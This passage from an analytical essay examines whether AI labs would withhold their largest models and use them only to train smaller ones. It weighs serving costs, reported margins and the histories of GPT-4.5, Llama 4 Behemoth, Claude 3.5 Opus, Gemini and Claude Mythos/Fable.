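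If the second explanation is right, research may be a stronger reason to withhold a large model than competition from a small one. A lab might decline to sell a model that earns well per chip-hour because its own researchers have a better use for the chips. That would only partly support the case for sealing, because a model the lab's researchers use heavily is harder to isolate.

### From shortage to surplus

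The contracts that labs sign to escape a chip shortage may outlast the shortage. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money for cloud computing no matter how little its customers use.

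Those customers have promised far less in return. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come.

If demand falls short, Anthropic will be paying for chips it can't fully use. It would then gain by selling its largest model to anyone who would pay more than the small extra cost of running it. A promise to keep that model sealed would therefore cost more just when the company most needed the money. If demand instead exceeds even the capacity in these contracts, chips will stay scarce and keeping the model sealed will cost less.

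Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling. At those rates, a lab whose demand forecast is off by a year ends up with several times as many chips as it needs, or only a fraction of them.

### What a high price shows

A lab's choice between its models depends on their margins, but outsiders can usually see only prices. In the case for sealing, a large model's high price is a sign that it is expensive to serve. Engineers such as Piotr Mazurek read the same prices as a sign of high margins.

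Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos 5 supports Mazurek's position. Nesov started with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and cheaper model that Anthropic sold for $5 per million input tokens. If its margin was 70 percent, those tokens cost $1.50 to process. Mythos 5 sells for $10 per million, and its cost depends on how many more active parameters it has. When a lab divides its training budget optimally, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute. Nesov thought Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the training compute of the Opus 4 generation, which would give it at most twice the active parameters. Processing a million input tokens would then cost at most $3, and the margin would be at least 70 percent.

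If this is right, Mythos 5 sells for twice the price of Opus 4.6 at no more than twice the cost, so it earns at least as much per chip-hour. But Nesov's starting figure, a 70 percent margin on Opus 4.6, is an assumption. If that margin were 40 percent, the same steps would give at least 40 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model.

One can also estimate the margin from hardware costs. In LMSYS's test on H100 servers, the chips reached about a quarter of their peak arithmetic speed when processing input text. At that efficiency on a rented GB200 rack, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters (Nesov's guess for Mythos 5) would cost about $1.20 per million input tokens to run, so a price of $10 would give a margin of 88 percent. At the same price, a model with 5.5 trillion active parameters would cost about $5, for a margin of 50 percent, and one with 11 trillion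 would have no margin. Someone who doesn't know the model's size therefore can't work out the margin from the price.

Besides a model's size, outsiders don't know how fully the operator keeps its chips occupied. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, stresses that the real cost depends on this utilisation, so a price cut might reflect better use of the chips or a subsidy. Outsiders also don't know what a lab pays for its chips, and Anthropic's payments vary widely between long and short contracts. Large customers may also pay less than the list price.

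The ratio of a lab's output price to its input price is easier to explain than the level of either. PitchBook points out that Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Opus, and that OpenAI charges six times as much on two of its models. It attributes this to the fact that generating output uses a lot of scarce high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek's costs support that explanation, since its output also costs five times as much as its input. But a lab with those costs would have the same five-to-one price ratio whether it charged exactly its costs or ten times its costs for both.

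Nesov adds that the ratio is partly the lab's choice. Output tokens cost more to produce as contexts lengthen, so a lab can allow longer contexts until the cost of output equals its price. Most tokens are input, and Nesov thinks the lab could sell output at cost and still make its profit on input.

### An average of 85 percent

Anthropic's prospectus partly resolves the dispute. Serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion give a margin of about 85 percent for the first half of 2026. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) presents the figure as an answer to people who doubted that the company made money on its tokens. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had inferred a margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter from data on computing.

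Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. That would imply a margin of 52 percent if every chip were serving customers, but the compute bill also includes research, which isn't a cost of serving. For this reason, Sacra warns that the ratio can't establish a gross margin.

The 85 percent figure may overstate Anthropic's margin. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has not published its payments to the three companies or its earnings from each marketplace. If it records the marketplaces' share as a selling expense, the margin on those tokens is lower than it looks. The figure also predates the third quarter's expensive contracts. Even so, the serving cost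 would have to be more than three times the reported amount to bring the margin down to 50 percent, so it seems safe to conclude that Anthropic's prices are mostly margin.

OpenAI's figures are older and less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises the company's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue, the category that includes serving, went to Microsoft. These totals don't show whether OpenAI lost money on each token, because the $34 billion also includes research and other costs.

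Even an exact figure for the company-wide margin isn't enough to choose between a large model and a small one. Suppose Anthropic's largest model brings in a fifth of its revenue. The average margin would be 85 percent if that model had a margin of 50 percent and the others about 94, but also if it had 95 percent and the others 82.5. If chips ran short, the largest model would be the obvious one to withdraw in the first case and the last one Anthropic should withdraw in the second.

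## Large models that were withdrawn or never sold

Anthropic's accounts can't show whether a large model earns more than a small one, but a lab that withdraws a large model, or never sells it, has presumably made that comparison. The usual examples for premise 3 are OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. Each supports the premise only if the lab held it back because of serving costs. For any of them to be a precedent for a sealed teacher, the lab must also have used it to train smaller models and guarded its weights better once it had no customers.

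### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a "research preview". It was the company's largest model at the time, though according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), OpenAI would not disclose its size or the computing power used to train it. ChatGPT subscribers paying $200 a month got it first. Developers could also use it through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. The Decoder reported that API access cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for the standard model, GPT-4o.

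OpenAI raised the problem of serving cost when it launched GPT‑4.5. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it therefore might not keep the model in the API for long. OpenAI said it had to balance serving existing models against building new ones.

OpenAI announced the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 within seven weeks of its release. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025, it said it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14 because the new GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks, with "much lower cost and latency".

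| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2 | $75 |
| Price per million output tokens | $8 | $150 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 38.0 |
| Hard mathematics (AIME'24) | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 35.1 | 37.3 |
| Difficult instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 49.1 | 54.0 |
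| Instructions spread over a conversation (MultiChallenge) | 38.3 | 43.8 |

GPT-4.5 was still slightly ahead on four of these six tests, but it cost far more to use than GPT-4.1. Summarising a 3,000-word contract, with about 4,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, cost 33 cents with GPT-4.5 and one cent with GPT-4.1.

Vladimir Nesov's method for estimating speed suggests why GPT-4.5 was so hard to run. He guessed that it had about 7.2 trillion total parameters, 900 billion of them active, the size that suits a 2025 training budget. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 3.6 terabytes. OpenAI didn't yet have enough GB200 racks, and the best machines it might have had in quantity were servers, each with eight B200 chips and about 1.5 terabytes of memory.

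The model would need five of those servers in a pipeline, with weights filling 47 percent of the memory. Reading a server's whole memory takes 24 milliseconds, so reading the weights in all five takes about 56 milliseconds. Reading the KV caches adds roughly 12 more. At 68 milliseconds per pass, a customer gets at most 44 tokens per second, even if speculative decoding triples the speed. On the older H100 servers, the same method gives a pipeline of 12 servers and about 23 tokens per second. One GB200 rack could have reached about 125 tokens per second. These estimates depend on the guessed size, and Nesov adds that if GPT-4.5 ran faster, it may have been smaller.

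The price is harder to explain than the speed. DeepSeek spent about $0.30 per million output tokens to serve a model with 37 billion active parameters on eight-chip servers. Scaling that to 900 billion active parameters gives around $7, a twentieth of what OpenAI charged. Small batches might account for much of the difference, since a model with few users can easily cost 20 times the minimum to serve. The rest could be profit, or a higher price meant to keep demand within what the servers could handle. OpenAI also charged only twice as much for output as for input, when the usual ratio is five or six, so the price probably wasn't a simple markup on cost.

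It isn't clear that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to train other models. In December 2024, when outsiders knew the model only as Orion, its code name, SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was holding it back to write and judge training data for smaller models, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI put it on sale eleven weeks later. The company has disclosed the reverse, that it trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models. When it announced GPT-4.5's removal, it promised to carry the model's creativity, humour and nuance into future models, which may or may not have meant distillation.

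Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which went on sale nine months before GPT-4.5. If they are right, GPT-4.5 probably played no part in the basic training of OpenAI's main products of 2025, though it could have supplied examples for the later stages.

GPT-4.5 also didn't become any better protected when developers lost access. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose it until June 27, 2026, when OpenAI retired it for "limited usage", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The model's weights therefore stayed for almost another year on machines that served the public. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any special protection for them since.

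### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 together with a smaller model, Maverick, which it released the same day. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Maverick had 400 billion, 17 billion of them active. Meta said that distilling Maverick from Behemoth had made Maverick substantially better. Meta did much of this distillation while Behemoth was still in training, which reduced the need to run Behemoth separately over the same text.

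Behemoth is a clear case of a large model that was used to train a smaller one and never went on sale. But serving cost was probably not the reason Meta withheld it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so others would have paid most of the cost of running Behemoth. The hardware of the time could also have run it. With 4-bit weights, Nesov's method gives a pipeline of four H100 servers and up to 60 tokens per second, much faster than GPT-4.5 would have run on the same machines.

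The Wall Street Journal gave a different reason in May 2025, reporting that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that the leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed abandoning it. Meta had said in April that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform rival labs' best models, despite using more than three times the training compute of GPT-4.

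Meta kept Behemoth's weights private, whereas anyone can download Maverick's. This protected Behemoth only as well as any other company's private model. There are no reports that Meta isolated it.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

When Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a small Haiku and a large Opus later that year. In October it released Haiku and an improved Sonnet, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus did not appear, and Understanding AI reported that Anthropic had removed the words "later this year" from its website.

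That December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at SemiAnalysis gave an explanation in *Scaling Laws* that matches premise 3 almost exactly. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic had used it to write training data for Sonnet and to score answers during Sonnet's training instead of selling it. They argued that releasing Opus as well made no economic sense, because the October Sonnet was much better than the June one and cost about the same to serve. They gave no source for this account.

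Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted this claim the next month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that, contrary to rumours, Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". He added that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier.

Those dates don't fit the model in the rumour. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a blog post with the same title as the essay, calculated that they mean roughly January to April 2024, which fits the Sonnet of June 2024. The October version came out only three months before Amodei's essay, so any training that turned the June model into the October one would almost certainly fall outside that period. Patel and colleagues had said that Opus improved the October version, so Amodei's statement, read narrowly, denied something they hadn't claimed.

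However, Amodei's denial probably covers the October version, although the dates alone leave the question open. The denial has no time limit, and "in any way" is strong language for someone leaving room for an exception. Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was still well ahead of DeepSeek's model at real-world coding, and the Sonnet that Anthropic was selling in January 2025 was the October version. He was therefore probably using the name for both versions and dating the long, expensive training run that they shared.

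The essay also suggests a different reason for Opus's absence. Amodei wrote that labs sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one try to get right. He was writing about AI companies in general, but his remark is consistent with a Bloomberg report, cited by Understanding AI, that Opus had fallen behind schedule.

The claim about serving cost comes from SemiAnalysis, not Anthropic, and the claim about teaching is disputed. Nothing is publicly known about how Anthropic guarded the model. If Anthropic concluded that a model of that class was uneconomic, it soon changed its mind. In May 2025 it began selling Claude Opus 4 at $75 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude 3 Opus.

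### The models OpenAI had no capacity for

In August 2025, a week after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had better models that it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

However, Altman didn't say these models were larger. A reasoning model can also be better, and cost more per request, because it writes more before it answers. OpenAI had sold such a product, o3-pro, since June. It gave better answers than o3 but took longer, and OpenAI said both used the same underlying model.

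One of the models Altman meant may have been the experimental system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Kourabi and Patel describe it as a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November. If they are right, OpenAI held that model back for only a few months. A lab that is short of chips has reason to delay a sale until more arrive, but it would keep a sealed model off the market however many chips it had.

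Altman said nothing about whether the unreleased models taught others or how OpenAI stored them.

### Gemini Flash and its teachers

Google has been unusually open about distillation. When it introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, it said it had distilled the model from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it said it also used distillation for later models of Flash size or smaller.

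Cost was clearly one reason Google made Flash, but it also sold the teacher, 1.5 Pro. Google had announced 1.5 Pro in February 2024, three months before Flash, and customers could choose between them. A lab that sells both models evidently expects some customers to pay more for the teacher, so Flash supports premise 2 better than it supports premise 3. Because 1.5 Pro was on sale, it also ran on public servers.

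Google stopped selling new models of its largest size. It announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Understanding AI pointed out a year later that no new Ultra had followed. Google had said that 1.5 Pro performed at a "broadly similar level" to 1.0 Ultra, and by the end of 2024 it said that the still smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on important tests. An unreleased Ultra could have contributed to the smaller models' gains, but so could better methods and longer training. Google has been less specific about which models it used to train the later versions of Flash.

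### OpenAI's price list in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was selling its models in named tiers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, a fast, inexpensive one. In September, OpenAI added Astra, a tier above Sol. The table gives launch prices per million tokens. The prices for GPT-5.6 come from Willison, those for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the other two from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

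| Model | Launch | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | June 2026 | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

In November OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, keeping the expensive tier on sale.

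OpenAI describes Astra as its "most capable model", and anyone with an API account can buy it. This is hard to reconcile with premise 3. OpenAI could still have something larger that it doesn't sell, but it isn't reserving the best model it advertises for teaching. Astra costs five times as much as GPT-6 Sol, and ChatGPT subscribers whose plan includes Astra have a cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs. Prices and caps like these let a lab that is short of chips ration a large model and still earn something from it.

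The premium for the top model has also shrunk. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output, while Astra costs five times as much as Sol. Better hardware for large models could explain this, but so could a smaller difference in size between Astra and Sol, or a lower profit margin on Astra.

OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing that would help choose among these explanations. It called the GPT-5.6 tiers "three model sizes" but has not published a parameter count for any of them, or for the GPT-6 models. It also has not said that it distilled Terra or Luna from Sol.

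The closest thing to such a statement is about Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI gave Sol a short prompt, and that Sol then found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the script for the later stages of Luna's training. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified this account. Even taken at face value, it describes Sol doing an engineer's job, and Luna may not have learned from anything Sol wrote. This matters for sealing because a model that only writes training examples can be kept isolated, while one that runs training jobs needs access to the systems that train other models.

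### Quality, safety and timing

It is hard to tell whether high serving cost or disappointing quality kept a model off the market, because a model is too expensive only relative to what people will pay for it. However, cheaper hardware should bring the model back if the reason was cost, and make little difference if the model wasn't good enough.

GPT-4.5 comes close to a test of this. GB200 racks spread during 2025 and could have run a model of the size Nesov estimated nearly three times as fast as five B200 servers. Adding reasoning was also an obvious way to improve GPT-4.5, which answered without reasoning first. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expected very good results from adding it to such a powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). OpenAI never released such a version, so the hardware can't have been the only obstacle.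 Nesov noticed the missing release but had no explanation for it.

Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5 because of timing. From about September 2024, labs had new ways of training models to reason, which Epoch AI estimates could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the basic training. In its illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on basic training and $2 million on the later stages could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding.

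On this account, OpenAI would have gone back to a smaller model even if large ones had been fairly cheap to serve. Epoch AI thinks serving cost may have contributed but is unsure how much, because if cost had been the main worry, OpenAI could have trained a larger model and then distilled it. The case for sealing attributes this strategy to the labs, but Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI chose a different one.

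OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3 percent on AIME'24, while GPT-4.5 scored 36.7. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 percent and o3-mini only 15, but few customers would pay 30 times as much for that advantage. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, told Axios that because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, basic training was no longer the best use of computing power.

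OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5's quality were mixed. Altman warned at the launch that it "won't crush benchmarks", Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying technical paper that it was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line a few hours later. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, told Big Technology that it was proof that making models larger still worked. These statements are compatible, because a model can improve as much as expected for its size and still be poor value compared with a smaller one trained in a new way.

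Understanding AI had applied similar reasoning to Claude 3.5 Opus before GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for the strongest version of o1, so some customers would clearly pay for quality. If Anthropic had had a much better model, it could have sold it at a high price. The argument depends on Anthropic having had chips to spare for such a product, which may not have been true in 2024, but it is more convincing now that OpenAI has tried selling GPT-4.5 through its API at a high price and given up within months.

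Safety explains little in the older cases. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 before release and found no significant increase in risk over existing models, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). The reports about Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus concern performance, schedules and money. Safety did affect the release of GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. The restriction was meant to limit what people could do with the model, and OpenAI planned from the start to open it to everyone. None of these labs has said that it kept a model off the market to stop someone from stealing the weights.

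If timing was the main cause, the cases from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what a lab would give up by sealing its best model now. Labs could easily give up a large model then because smaller ones were improving fast and labs lacked the machines to serve anything bigger. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had solved the problems holding back its basic training. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, but it chose to sell the kind of product that a lab would give up by sealing its best model in late 2026.

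## Claude Mythos and Fable, a large model that went on general sale

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the hardest case to reconcile with premise 3. In a leaked draft from March 2026, Anthropic described it as larger than any model it had sold and very expensive to serve. In June, the company put a model of the same class on general sale. If the case for sealing is right about incentives, Anthropic should have kept such a model to itself and sold smaller ones trained with its help.

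### The leaked draft

An incorrect setting in the software behind Anthropic's website left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft blog post announcing a new tier of models "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*.

In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and warned that it would be expensive for customers too. It said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). This is about as direct a statement in favour of premise 1 as any company has made. But Anthropic wrote it for customers, and a company about to charge a high price has reason to say its costs are high.

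Another reason for a slow release, according to the draft, was that Anthropic believed Mythos was far ahead of other models at hacking and wanted people who defend software to have it before attackers did.

### A few customers in April

On April 7 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company decided against general release "largely" because of these abilities. That wording allows for other reasons, and the March draft suggests that cost was one.

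When Anthropic announced the Project Glasswing programme, it priced the Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic allowed internal use of the model while it was off general sale. An early version had been available since February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

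### General sale in June

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than the Preview but twice the price of Opus 4.8.

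Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Engineers could have worked on efficiency during the same weeks, and no public information shows whether that or the safeguards took longer. Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after the Preview and about fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. So serving cost didn't prevent general sale and delayed it by a few months at most, perhaps less if the safeguards weren't ready.

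A shortage of chips did affect how Anthropic sold the model. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, had it at no extra cost only until June 22, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic said it would extend the period "if capacity allows". A subscriber who uses an expensive model heavily takes up chips without bringing in more money, so requiring credits was a sensible way to ration access. By November, the standard subscription plans included Fable again, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

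The most serious interruption, which was unrelated to cost, came after the June launch, when Anthropic suspended both models for a time. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

General sale also removed any protection against theft that the restricted release might have offered. Anthropic confirmed in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version that the public and restricted models have "identical model weights". Anyone who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable would also have Mythos, and could run it without the separate systems that block dangerous requests.

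### Whether the June model was smaller

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have established whether Mythos 5 is smaller than Mythos Preview or whether Anthropic distilled it from the Preview. Both questions matter a lot for premise 3, and the clues are weak.

The price is one clue to the Preview's size. If Anthropic's margin and efficiency had stayed the same, a price cut of 60 percent would mean that the Preview had two and a half times as many active parameters as the model on general sale. But the number of customers also changed, and a model that serves a few dozen organisations may run in small batches, which can easily multiply the cost of a token by 20. General sale could therefore have made the model much cheaper to serve even if Anthropic hadn't changed the weights.

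Anthropic says that it trained Fable 5.1, the September version, partly on "synthetic data generated by other models". This doesn't imply that a larger model generated the data, because Anthropic used the same words about Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any earlier Claude.

If the two models are the same size, then Anthropic took the largest model it was known to have, made it more efficient, and sold it to the public within months. Premise 3 would then be false for one of the leading labs. Premise 1 would also look weaker, because the cost of serving a very large model would depend heavily on engineering and the number of customers.

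If Mythos 5 is instead a smaller model distilled from the Preview, Anthropic did roughly what supporters of sealing describe by keeping the large model off general sale and selling a derivative. This would also be excellent evidence for premise 2, because Anthropic told its partners that Mythos 5 would be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the Preview in most cases. But it would make sealing a weaker defence against theft, because a spy who couldn't reach the Preview could steal a derivative that was just as good from an ordinary data centre.

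Anthropic might also have trained a smaller model from scratch with better methods, without using the Preview. The episode would then show only that newer models tend to be more efficient.

### Two more price cuts

Anthropic has since updated Fable twice. The table gives its prices per million tokens, along with those of its cheaper Opus models.

| Model | On sale (2026) | Input | Output | Cached input |
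|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Opus 5 | Summer | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

Even the first Fable cost less than Claude 3 Opus or Claude Opus 4, whose output sold for $75.

Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic kept the old base price for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input by 75 percent. Cached input is text whose KV cache the operator has kept from an earlier request, a practice DeepSeek also follows.

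The change matters most for agents, which send their whole working history back to the model at every step. In a hypothetical job of 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model. Over the job, the model writes 50,000 tokens and reads 100,000 new ones, but it rereads nearly 5 million. The bill below leaves out the small surcharge for storing a cache.

| Model | New input | Output | Cached input | Total |
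|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $4.95 | $8.45 |
| Fable 5.1 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $1.24 | $4.74 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $2.00 | $0.99 | $3.79 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.99 | $2.39 |

The price of output fell by 20 percent between June and November, but the cost of this job fell by 55 percent. Most customers saved less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that the September version would save 25 percent on typical work.

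Reloading a stored cache takes very little arithmetic, so its cost depends on the size of the cache and hardly on the number of active parameters. That may be why Anthropic now charges the same for cached input on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although everything else costs twice as much on Fable. The hypothetical job therefore costs only 1.6 times as much on Fable as on Opus.

Fable 5.2 also generates text up to 30 percent faster than 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Smaller batches alone would have raised the cost per token, so to offer more speed at a lower price, Anthropic must have improved its hardware or software, made the model smaller, or accepted a lower margin.

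Competition probably contributed. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, notes that Fable 5.2 undercut it by 20 percent while Anthropic was trying to revive its revenue growth. The two labs were competing on price for customers of their most expensive models, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for keeping such models off the market.

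### Opus 5, at half the price

The best evidence on the other side is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released within about two months of Fable 5 at exactly half the price for every kind of token. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* collected results for both models, including those from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests of useful work.

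| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 61 | 60 |
| Average cost per task on the index | $2.03 | $2.75 |
| Coding (CursorBench 3.2) | 70% | 70.5% |
| Average cost per task on CursorBench | $8.23 | $17.32 |

Fable's safeguards passed some of the index's questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the comparison slightly favours Opus 5. Still, a customer with ordinary work had little reason to pay double for Fable.

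Opus 5's one clear weakness was factual knowledge. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news summary, reports that it knew fewer facts than Fable 5. On a test of factual recall, its hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know) was 50 percent, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Alibaba's student models similarly kept up with their teacher in mathematics but fell behind on knowledge. So Opus 5 may well be smaller than Fable 5, and Fable or Mythos may have helped to train it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size or training methods, beyond saying that some of the data came from other models.

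If Opus 5 is a derivative, it strongly supports premise 2, at least for everyday work. It supports premise 3 much less, because Anthropic kept selling the larger model. As soon as OpenAI had a cheaper model that was about as good as GPT-4.5, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. Anthropic was later in a similar position but released two more versions of Fable.

Anthropic was soon in that position again. In September, three weeks after Fable 5.1, it released Opus 5.5, which it said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) performed "at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Fable 5.1 cost 150 percent more than Opus 5.5.

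### Cost per finished task

The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 also show why the price of a token is a poor guide to what customers pay. A customer wants a finished piece of work, and its cost depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Opus 5's tokens cost half as much as Fable 5's, but its tasks on the Intelligence Index cost 74 percent as much, so it must have used about one and a half times as many tokens. On CursorBench it used about 5 percent fewer tokens than Fable, so customers saved slightly more than half. Output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than Opus 5's ($30 per million compared with $25), but Sol scored 59 on the index at an average of only $1.54 per task.

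The cost of a task depends heavily on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less per token than Opus 5, and Anthropic says typical work costs 40 percent less. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the 40 percent saving holds at the default effort, but that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

A smaller model may need so much extra reasoning that it costs more than a larger one. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's changes to real software are good enough to adopt. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task. The smaller Opus 5.5 needed maximum effort to get nearly the same score and cost $12.82. Cached tokens cost the same on both models and other tokens cost half as much on Opus, so Opus must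 have used between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many tokens.

Running the larger model at maximum effort can also waste money. Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at that setting and scored lower than it did at the next setting down.

These results complicate premise 1, because the lab also pays for every token its models use. If a small model needs three times as many tokens as the large one to do a job, it must cost less than a third as much per token to serve before the lab saves money by selling it instead. It probably does cost that little on short, easy jobs, but on difficult programming work the lab might need fewer chips to serve the large model.

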